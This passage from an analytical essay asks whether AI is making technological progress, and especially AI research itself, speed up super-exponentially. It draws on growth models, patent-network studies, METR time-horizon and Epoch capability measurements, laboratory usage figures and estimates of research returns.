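This equation roughly describes an AI tool that makes every biologist more productive, because the tool multiplies progress that biologists were already making. The earlier equation roughly describes an AI system that adds discoveries of its own, at a rate that doesn't depend on how advanced biology already is. AI could plausibly do both.

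The new equation soon gives absurd results if taken literally. If d is 0.01 and x starts at 1, the growth rate of y rises from 0.31 to 1.2 in five years and to about 81 in ten, when y would be multiplying by roughly 10³⁵ a year. In a milder version, each *doubling* of x adds 0.01 to the growth rate of y. Since x doubles 13 times in ten years, the factor by which y multiplies each year rises from 1.35 to 1.54 over the decade. That is still super-exponential, but someone with ten noisy data points might easily miss it.

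Supporters of the wider claim therefore have to show that biology's growth rate keeps rising as AI advances, not just that biology has sped up since AI arrived.

Whether progress appears to accelerate can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Chips have natural units, such as calculations per dollar, but biotechnology has no single measure of this kind, which leaves more room to pick one that happens to curve upwards.

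### Why bottlenecks stop the acceleration

Amdahl's law, which Huang cites for computers, also applies to research. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s) times faster. Speeding up 30 percent of a process tenfold makes the whole only 1.37 times faster, because the other 70 percent takes as long as before.

| Share of the work that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
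|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The first row shows a serious problem for any feedback loop. The first tenfold improvement in the tool speeds up the whole process by 37 percent, and the second makes the resulting process less than 4 percent faster.

Suppose x speeds up 30 percent of the research behind y, the slow field. However large x becomes, it can raise the growth rate of y from 0.3 to at most 0.43. Progress in y accelerates for a while and then grows exponentially at the new rate, so even help that acts on the growth rate produces only a one-time increase in that rate.

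The formula assumes that p stays the same, which a supporter of the wider claim can reasonably dispute. People redesign processes when one step becomes cheap, and AI may take over more of the steps. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which AI automates a growing share of the tasks. In the model, discoveries in one field help researchers in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

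In one of their simulations, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Ord thinks recent economic models make infinite growth too easy to reach, partly because they ignore generation time. But very fast growth would vindicate the proponents even if it never became infinite. The important disagreement is about how soon AI can take over the slow steps. In the table, automating 99 percent of the work instead of 90 percent raises the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 100, so automating the last few tasks adds more speed than automating all the earlier ones.

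### More combinations than anyone can try

The idea that new technologies can combine with all the old ones supports a positive k. If inventors tried every possible pair and a fixed share of them worked, new ideas would arrive at a rate roughly proportional to the square of the number of existing ones. This is the equation for a single technology with k = 1, and its solution reaches infinity in a finite time.

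The economist Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a model on this idea and reached a much less explosive conclusion. In the model, researchers create new ideas by combining old ones, as plant breeders cross two varieties to get a third. Each attempt takes effort and may fail. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* recounts Weitzman's example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials as the filament of a light bulb. The work was in testing the materials, which anyone could have listed.

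As ideas accumulate, there are soon more possible combinations than anybody has the resources to develop. Growth then depends on the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones. If a laboratory can test 1,000 pairs of ideas a year and 1 percent of them work, it gets ten new ideas a year whether it has 5,000 untested pairs or 5 million. For its stock of ideas to grow exponentially, its testing capacity has to grow exponentially too.

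Charles Jones, an economist who worked with Bloom, shows in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that combinations can lead to ordinary exponential growth even when their number explodes. Most combinations are poor and very good ones are extremely rare, so the best result improves slowly as people try more of them. In one standard distribution with this pattern, the best of 1,000 random attempts is about 7.5 times as good as the average one, and the best of a million is about 14.4 times as good, so making a thousand times as many attempts less than doubles the best result.

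Weitzman's model doesn't refute the proponents, because AI could raise the capacity to develop ideas. Software that predicts which combinations will fail lets the laboratory skip them. If it raised the success rate from 1 to 5 percent, the laboratory would get 50 new ideas a year instead of ten. But a success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so better selection can multiply the laboratory's output by at most 100. Further growth would require more tests. AI systems can run many of these themselves in software and mathematics, but in biology someone usually has to build and staff more laboratories.

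### Do fields that draw on fast-growing fields grow faster?

Patents provide the broadest evidence on how technologies help one another. Each patent cites the earlier patents it builds on, so researchers can count how often inventors in one field draw on work in another.

In *Innovation Network*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) analysed 1.8 million US patents. They mapped citations between fields from 1975 to 1994, then predicted each field's patenting from 1995 to 2004 using patenting in the fields it drew on. For example, coatings and nuclear and X-ray technology produced similar numbers of patents from 1975 to 1984. The field that coatings drew on most then grew much faster than the one that nuclear and X-ray technology drew on most, and after 1995 patenting in coatings grew twice as fast as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

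The economists controlled for each field's usual size and for changes that affected all fields in the same year. Across 353 detailed fields, 10 percent more predicted patenting went with 3 to 4 percent more actual patenting. The predictions explained about 14 percent of the variation within fields. Shared customers could also make related fields grow together, so they checked whether growth in the fields that *use* a technology predicted its patenting equally well. It didn't, which supports the idea that knowledge flowed from one field to the next.

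This is good evidence that technologies help one another, but mostly when they are closely related. Ten years after an invention, 51 percent of the citations to it still come from its own detailed field and 75 percent from its own broad category. The ten most important outside fields account for most of the measurable effect. Kerr concludes that advances can matter greatly to nearby fields but rarely to very distant ones. Drugs lie at the edge of the network, which gives little reason to think they help computing much. The results also depend on keeping at least some computing and communication fields in the data. Proponents could take this as a sign that computing is unusually helpful to other fields, but it also weakens the evidence that the remaining fields help one another.

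In *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) examined growth rates more directly, using nearly 10 million US patents from 1836 to 2017 in about 650 fields. Fields that cited fast-growing fields tended to grow faster. When the researchers shuffled the citation links at random, the relationship disappeared, so a general boom in patenting can't explain it.

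In their model, a field's growth rate is

growth rate = contribution of its own research + β × average growth rate of the fields it cites

where the average includes the field itself and gives more weight to fields that it cites more often. The constant β (beta) measures how strongly growth passes through the network. If β is below 1, growth rates settle at constant levels. If it is above 1, they keep rising.

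Pichler and colleagues estimated β at 0.85 for growth over one year, 0.93 over five years and 0.94 over ten. If research in every field directly contributed 1 percentage point of growth, a β of 0.85 would turn that into 6.7 points, and a β of 0.94 into nearly 17. Growth in this model remains exponential even when technologies amplify one another this much.

The gap between 0.94 and 1 is small, but about eight times the standard error of the estimate. A boom in a group of related fields could also push the estimate up without any knowledge passing between them. But the links have strengthened over the last 70 years. If β rose from 0.94 to 0.97, the amplification would double and growth would speed up for a time, even though β would still be below 1. This is probably the best argument from the patent data for the wider claim.

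The links can also slow a field down. In an example with two technologies, research effort grows by 2 percent a year in one and 5 percent in the other. Without links, the technologies grow at those same rates. If each draws equally on both, the slow one speeds up to 2.75 percent, but the fast one drops to 4.25 percent because it relies partly on knowledge from a field that advances more slowly. If the slow field's research effort then starts growing by 4 percent a year, both growth rates rise, to 4.25 and 4.75 percent.

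Pichler and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to data up to 2002 and forecasting patents from 2003 to 2017. Its errors were on average 20 percentage points smaller than those of forecasts that treated each field separately. When they supplied the actual later growth of the cited fields, the improvement was 28 points. The network forecasts were significantly better in 41 percent of fields and significantly worse in 18 percent.

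Medicine looks more central in this work than drugs do in the earlier study. In the one-year estimates, a field that covers diagnosis and surgery passes on more growth to other fields than any other. But that field consists largely of instruments and imaging, so we can learn little from it about gene editing or drug discovery.

Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018), in *Technology networks*, looked for groups of fields that reinforce one another in closed loops. Fields in these groups had on average twice as many patents as other fields at the start of the period and ten times as many by 2011. The loops may well have caused some of this growth, but fields with many patents also form more links, so they are more likely to be in a loop.

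### How widely rates of improvement differ

Patent counts don't measure how much a product has improved. Christopher Magee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several colleagues have therefore collected performance records, such as the energy a battery stores. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) lists improvement rates for 28 technologies from this work and adds its own estimate for corn. The rates are continuous, like the 0.9 and 0.3 in the equations above, so a rate of 36.3 percent means that performance multiplies by 1.44 each year.

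| Technology | Rate of improvement | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical data transmission | 65.1% | 1.92 | 1.1 years |
| Wireless data transmission | 50.4% | 1.66 | 1.4 years |
| Processor chips | 36.3% | 1.44 | 1.9 years |
| Genome sequencing | 29.3% | 1.34 | 2.4 years |
| Superconductivity | 9.5% | 1.10 | 7.3 years |
| Batteries | 7.0% | 1.07 | 9.9 years |
| Electric motors | 3.1% | 1.03 | 22 years |
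| Hybrid corn (yield) | 1.5% | 1.02 | 46 years |

Genome sequencing improved almost as fast as processors, so biotechnology isn't always slow, but most technologies are. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) estimated yearly improvement rates for 1,757 technologies that cover 97 percent of US patents. The average was 19 percent, and 83 percent of the technologies improved by less than 25 percent a year. Only 201 improved faster than computer chips, and more than half of those were in computing and communications. The estimates were 7.1 percent for the largest pharmaceutical field and 5.6 percent for methods that use enzymes to make, detect or copy biological molecules.

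These differences are hard to reconcile with the simple equations for two technologies, in which the slower one eventually improves as fast as the faster one. Suppose better processors had at first added only 0.1 percent a year to the performance of electric motors. Under those equations, the help from processors would account for more than half of the motors' performance within about 18 years, and motors would soon be improving almost as fast as processors. Engineers have used computers to design motors for decades, but motors have not improved anywhere near that fast, most likely because of bottlenecks.

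Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, offer a more specific reason. In their model, science and technology help each other, as when better lenses led to better telescopes and new astronomy, and inventors combine the resulting ideas. This produces exponential growth everywhere, but some products benefit less than others, partly because more of their components affect one another. A programmer can often replace one part of a program without touching the rest, but changing one part of an engine may cause problems with heat, weight or vibration elsewhere, so many good ideas can't be used. Products also differ in how much they gain from a change in size, and few gain as much as chips do when their components shrink.

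Singh and colleagues point to many studies in which individual technologies fluctuate around constant exponential trends for decades. If rising levels in one field regularly raised growth rates in others, most of these trends should bend upwards. Nagy and colleagues did find such bends in information technology, but over a much longer period and across successive technologies, from mechanical calculators to chips. Both findings can be right if most technologies improve steadily and acceleration comes from occasional switches to ones that improve faster.

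### What patent data cannot show

The figures for all 1,757 technologies are less certain than they look, because Singh and colleagues had measured performance for only 30 of them. They noticed that technologies whose patents are central in the citation network tend to improve faster, and used this pattern to estimate the rest. Their highest estimate, for software that manages networks, is 229 percent a year, far above any rate in Barry and colleagues' table. Because the estimates rely on citations, they can't provide independent evidence that links between fields cause faster improvement.

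Patents also reflect how companies use the law. When Barry and colleagues applied this kind of method to hybrid corn, patents filed before 2008 gave a rate of 1.5 percent, in line with field tests. Patenting practices changed in 2008, and estimates that included later patents no longer matched the harvests. In AI, many important methods appear in open publications or remain secret, so patent data probably omit much of what AI contributes to other fields.

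The network studies have a more basic limitation as evidence about acceleration. Acemoglu and colleagues removed changes common to all fields to find out why some grew faster than others, which would also have removed any acceleration in technology as a whole. Pichler and colleagues used a fixed list of fields, which leaves out the emergence of new ones. Kurzweil's argument depends on such new technologies, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that large leaps may not spread the way ordinary inventions do.

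Citations are also an imperfect record of which technologies helped which. Inventors in some fields routinely cite a standard set of patents to show that their own idea is new, and when one technology helps another through scientific research, patents may not record it. According to *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023), it remains uncertain how a sudden change in one sector spreads to others. Large language models may be such a change, but the patent data in these studies end between 2004 and 2017, before the models were widely used.

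## Is AI progress speeding up, and is AI the cause?

For AI models, researchers have more direct evidence of progress than patents. If AI is speeding up its own development, its growth rate should be rising, and the growing share of research done by AI should explain the rise. A rising growth rate alone wouldn't show this, because new methods and bigger budgets can also cause one.

### Earlier trends that seemed to accelerate

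In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray examined how much computing a dollar had bought since 1890 and saw three periods. He multiplied each machine's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, then divided by the price of the system over three years.

| Period | Technology | Doubling time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 to 1960 | Machines without transistors | 7 years | 1.10 |
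| 1955 to 1985 | Separate electronic components | 2.3 years | 1.35 |
| 1985 to 1999 | Chips with very many transistors | 1 year | 2 |

The doubling time shrank in two steps, each of which came with a new technology. Between the steps, growth was roughly exponential. Gray attributed the last period's pace to hardware that improved by 60 percent a year and software that improved by 40 percent.

Nagy and colleagues later tested for acceleration statistically. They fitted each of their six series of record performances with the curve

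y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the level and the pace. The important constant is λ (lambda). As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero and performance becomes infinite. The estimates of λ were negative in all six series, by more than chance would explain.

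A curve made of two exponentials scored slightly better in five of the six series, even after a penalty for its extra constants. The double exponential that Kurzweil favours, in which the growth rate grows exponentially, scored worse than the smooth curve in four. None of these differences was large enough to be conclusive.

Later developments count against the smooth curve. Its data came from a collection that other researchers had published in 2006, and several of the trends have slowed since, including those in disk storage and optical fibre. Rieber found a similar slowdown in DRAM, the main memory of most computers. Manufacturers had quadrupled the capacity of a chip every three years for two decades, but between 2006 and 2010 they doubled it only once.

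Computing per dollar has kept growing exponentially, but more slowly than in Gray's third period. Like Gray's measure, Epoch AI's price-performance series for AI chips multiplies operations by bits. It grew 1.49-fold a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The comparison is rough because Gray priced whole systems and Epoch priced only chips. Still, the doubling time appears to have lengthened since 1999, when Gray's chart seemed to show it shrinking.

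### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how. METR pays skilled professionals to do well-defined tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

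chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work rather than the model's working time, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Exponential growth at a constant rate fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth then sped up. METR (2026) revised its task set in January, which makes it possible to compare doubling times between periods and between task sets.

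| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time is shorter for more recent models on both METR's original and revised tasks, so the revision alone doesn't explain the acceleration. But the revision did shorten the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, because it lowered the time horizons of older models and raised those of some newer ones.

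METR changed the tasks again in November 2026, adding much longer ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that the longest horizon of any public model is 27 hours. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old seven-month doubling time.

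But 3.6 months is about 110 days, almost exactly the doubling time measured on the original tasks for models since 2024. If the doubling time had kept shrinking, it should have been well below that by late 2026. The three sets of tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a single change to a steeper exponential fits the data at least as well as continuing acceleration does.

These numbers are uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and had to estimate the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) pointed to one model whose horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current rate, so a single new model can't show that the trend has changed.

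The trend is more certain than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The analysis couldn't rule out an error that grows with the length of the task, which might arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people.

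The most likely reason for the faster pace is reinforcement learning, in which developers have a model attempt many problems and reward it for correct answers. The essay *METR Time Horizons* argues that AI companies could expand this kind of training very quickly because they had spent so little on it before. Once it takes up a large part of their computing budgets, it can't grow faster than those budgets. The essay therefore predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027. The pace hadn't slowed by November 2026, but the argument is still a good reason not to project tenfold yearly growth for a decade.

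### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks are useful only for a few years, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of them into one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The constant a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, Epoch can estimate all these values together and compare models that have no benchmark in common. It fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

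Epoch estimates that the best score rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and about 14 points a year afterwards. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI released the first prominent one in September 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this was a break or part of a smooth curve. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data set, checked how well they predicted the following six months, then added another observation and repeated. The four data sets were the ECI, METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

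Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best predicted the first three measures. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted individual measures almost as well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise rate, the same problem Nagy and colleagues had fifteen years earlier.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't concentrated on training for. The other three measures cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. This suggests that progress sped up mainly in the skills that developers trained hardest, though Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared.

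There may also have been a second break. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, which includes models it hasn't released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

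Two breaks in little more than a year would be much better evidence for super-exponential growth than one, because a smooth upward bend looks like a series of breaks. But this break depends heavily on models that nobody outside the company can test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the acceleration is real but concedes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise no change in pace. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raised the same possibility earlier in the year and suggested that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain Mythos.

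### Could the scale be creating the acceleration?

Nobody knows whether a one-point gain on the ECI represents the same improvement at 120 as at 160. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps. As with chess ratings, whether AI appears to be accelerating may therefore depend on the choice of scale.

Time horizons are measured in familiar units, but the same objection applies. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may take more or less progress than going from one-month to two-month tasks. A programmer who can manage a month-long project can probably manage a two-month one without learning much more. If AI is similar, its time horizon could grow faster and faster while its underlying skills improve at a steady rate.

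OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure, perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. On the ECI, however, progress had already sped up in 2024. Perplexity reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, so it misses what reinforcement learning adds. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be partly an artefact of how the company measured perplexity.

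Agreement between measures therefore matters more than the shape of any one measure's trend. Most measures show faster progress at some time since 2024, but the start date and size of the speedup vary between them.

### The falling price of the same ability

Measuring the price of reaching a fixed score avoids part of this problem, because dollars are a natural unit and the level of ability stays constant. For each score, researchers find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date and calculate how fast the price falls. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price had been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving every 3.2 months.

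The price of a particular level of performance can fall much faster. In January 2025, answering PhD-level science questions with 75 percent accuracy cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year. Prices probably fall fastest soon after AI first reaches a score, because the first model to do so is often large and expensive and developers haven't yet tried to make it cheap. An analyst who always picked recently achieved scores would therefore find very rapid declines, whether or not progress was accelerating.

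Better hardware explains only part of the fall. In SemiAnalysis's test with coding agents, performance per dollar rose about 2.7-fold a year from Hopper to Blackwell, which leaves a factor of nearly five to be explained by smaller and better-trained models. Such models are one form of algorithmic progress, which means getting better results from the same amount of computing. Algorithmic progress has also made training more efficient. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months since 2012, a gain of 2.8 times a year.

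Each figure is an average over its whole period, so neither shows whether the pace has changed. To find acceleration, researchers would have to compare the rates of decline in successive years for scores that were equally new at the start.

### From checkable problems to ordinary work

AI has advanced furthest where a computer can check the result. Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language in which software can verify every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. Shortening a proof is an ideal problem for AI because the checker immediately shows whether each shorter version still works.

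Models do much worse when people have to judge the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests from METR's November update. In one, models designed new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this weakness directly affects how much of the research AI can take over.

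The same pattern appears in office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

A snapshot like this can't show how fast models are improving at such work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that progress is much slower than the benchmarks imply. Naam says the length of tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

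OpenAI's figures suggest that whether AI progress is speeding up depends on how reliable the AI has to be. *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October, and from 13 to 35 percent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the success rate follows the kind of curve METR uses, the length of task the agents can complete 50 percent of the time rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling roughly every five months. But the length they can complete 80 percent of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

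This calculation is crude because it draws each curve through just two points and extends it to much shorter tasks, but it shows how Naam and METR could both be right. Agents may be getting much better at long tasks while still failing too often at short ones to work unsupervised. METR has found similar trends at both success rates on its own tasks, so the gap may exist because real work is messier.

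### How much research AI does at the laboratories

AI companies use a great deal of AI in their research. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran AI agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday by a person. Until June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. By October, the median had reached $2,400 a day, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

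These figures measure research inputs rather than results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI hasn't shown that three times as much agent time produces three times as much science. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's researchers also had much more computing power by then, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

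Output is also an imperfect measure of productivity. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI can write longer programs than a task needs, and someone still has to decide what to build and review the result.

People's estimates of how much AI helps them are also unreliable. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on projects they knew well. They took 19 percent longer when allowed to use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their effect. In a later survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast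 that it would do so by 2.5 in March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

OpenAI used a more revealing measure, asking its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. If a team's output were proportional to its computing power, giving up 30 percent would be worthwhile only if agents raised output at least 1.4-fold. The equivalent figure for staff is about 1.7-fold. Output probably rises less than proportionally with computing power or staff, so these values may be too high. Even so, they are far below the eightfold increase in code, or the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la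 IA* (2026).

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct attempt to connect AI's work to the pace of progress. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and agent use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

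METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which fits the slower growth of new computing capacity since 2023. It thinks other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions match his own but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

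AI is very probably speeding up AI research, perhaps by a factor of 1.2 to 2. At that strength, this feedback loop may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

### Algorithms and chips that AI has designed

Some of AI's contributions are easier to measure because they make specific software or hardware faster. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. Another program runs and scores each version, and AlphaEvolve builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve therefore works only on problems where a computer can calculate the score.

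AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the general method that had been the best since 1969. It also improved how Google assigns work to its machines, which recovered 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources.

AlphaEvolve contributed most clearly to the feedback loop by speeding up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on. It made one important part of the calculation 23 percent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. The overall saving was much smaller because that part took up only about 5 percent of the training time, an example of Amdahl's law. A saving of 1 percent is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it is tiny compared with the 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithmic progress as a whole. AI would need to find around a hundred independent savings of this size each year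 to match that gain.

AI also helps to design chips, and thousands of circuits in Nvidia's Hopper were designed with its help. Google has used its AI system AlphaChip to arrange the components of several generations of its AI chips, though other researchers dispute how much better its layouts are than those of conventional software. Any gains from better chips reach AI slowly, because a new chip takes years to design, make and install, while an improved algorithm can go into the next training run.

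### Can automated research outrun diminishing returns?

Economists often use a number called r to study whether progress would keep accelerating if AI took over all the work of improving AI software. It is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, this extra effort more than makes up for ideas becoming harder to find, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the feedback equation for a single technology, k equals 1 − 1/r.

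Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r in 2025, with 1.2 in the middle.

| r | Research effort for the next doubling | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times as much | 2.8 times as long |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times as much | 11 percent shorter |
| 3.6 | 1.2 times as much | 39 percent shorter |

The range includes both a rapid slowdown and a rapid acceleration, so the estimates can't settle the question. They are hard to improve because research effort, computing power and algorithms have all grown together, and it isn't clear which produced the gains.

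The table also assumes that AI researchers can work without more computing power, and sceptics doubt this. An AI researcher may think of many ways to train a better model, but testing them takes chips, which laboratories are short of. Suppose that researchers and computing power can partly replace each other, and that research speed is proportional to the square root of each. A hundred times as many researchers with the same computing power would then make research only ten times faster. If every idea needs its own large experiment and the chips are already busy, more researchers would not speed up research at all.

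In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four leading AI companies to try to measure how far researchers can substitute for computing power. In one version of their analysis, researchers could do so easily. In another, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on the best models, they could do so almost not at all. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

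Those who expect acceleration reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments, and that with every gain in efficiency the next experiment needs less computing power. METR found no strong evidence at Anthropic that a lack of computing power, data or new ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This counts against the sceptics, at least in the short run. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and says it isn't confident in its current view.

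People remain a bottleneck too. Without help, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. In the six months to August, more than half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. People also choose which ideas to pursue, and METR's tests suggest AI is still weak at that kind of judgement.

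### What would show that growth is super-exponential?

Another year of METR's measurements probably won't show whether the doubling time is shrinking. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in a year. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent less time than the one before, close to the result for an r of 1.2, it will grow about 14-fold. These forecasts differ by a factor of about 1.4, while errors in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3. After two years the difference would be clear, with growth of about 100-fold in the first case and 1,400-fold in the second.

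By then METR might have no way to measure them. A hundred times 27 hours is more than a year of full-time work, and no one can pay hundreds of professionals to spend a year on test tasks. Measures without such a ceiling would be more useful, especially the amount of computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If that amount halved in eight months, then six, then four, with no matching rise in researchers or experiments, it would be strong evidence of acceleration. A steady halving time, however short, would point to ordinary exponential progress.

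Repeating METR's study of Anthropic would test whether the speed-up comes from a feedback loop that is getting stronger, which should raise it from two times to three and then four, or from a one-time gain from coding agents, which should leave it at about two. The result would be more convincing if the same pattern appeared at other laboratories and on tasks like WeirdML that developers don't train for.

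The most informative change would be in which research tasks still require people. If AI begins to choose research directions and design evaluations that experts find useful, the share of research that can speed up will grow, and so will AI's maximum effect on its own progress. Progress should instead settle at a faster but constant rate if agents run ever more experiments but people still have to choose and judge them.

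## How much AI speeds up biotechnology

Biology is harder for AI to speed up than AI research is, because many biology experiments involve waiting for cells, animals or patients. But if AI is speeding up technology in general, biotechnology should be improving faster than it used to, which can be checked against decades of records.

### DNA became cheaper while drugs became dearer

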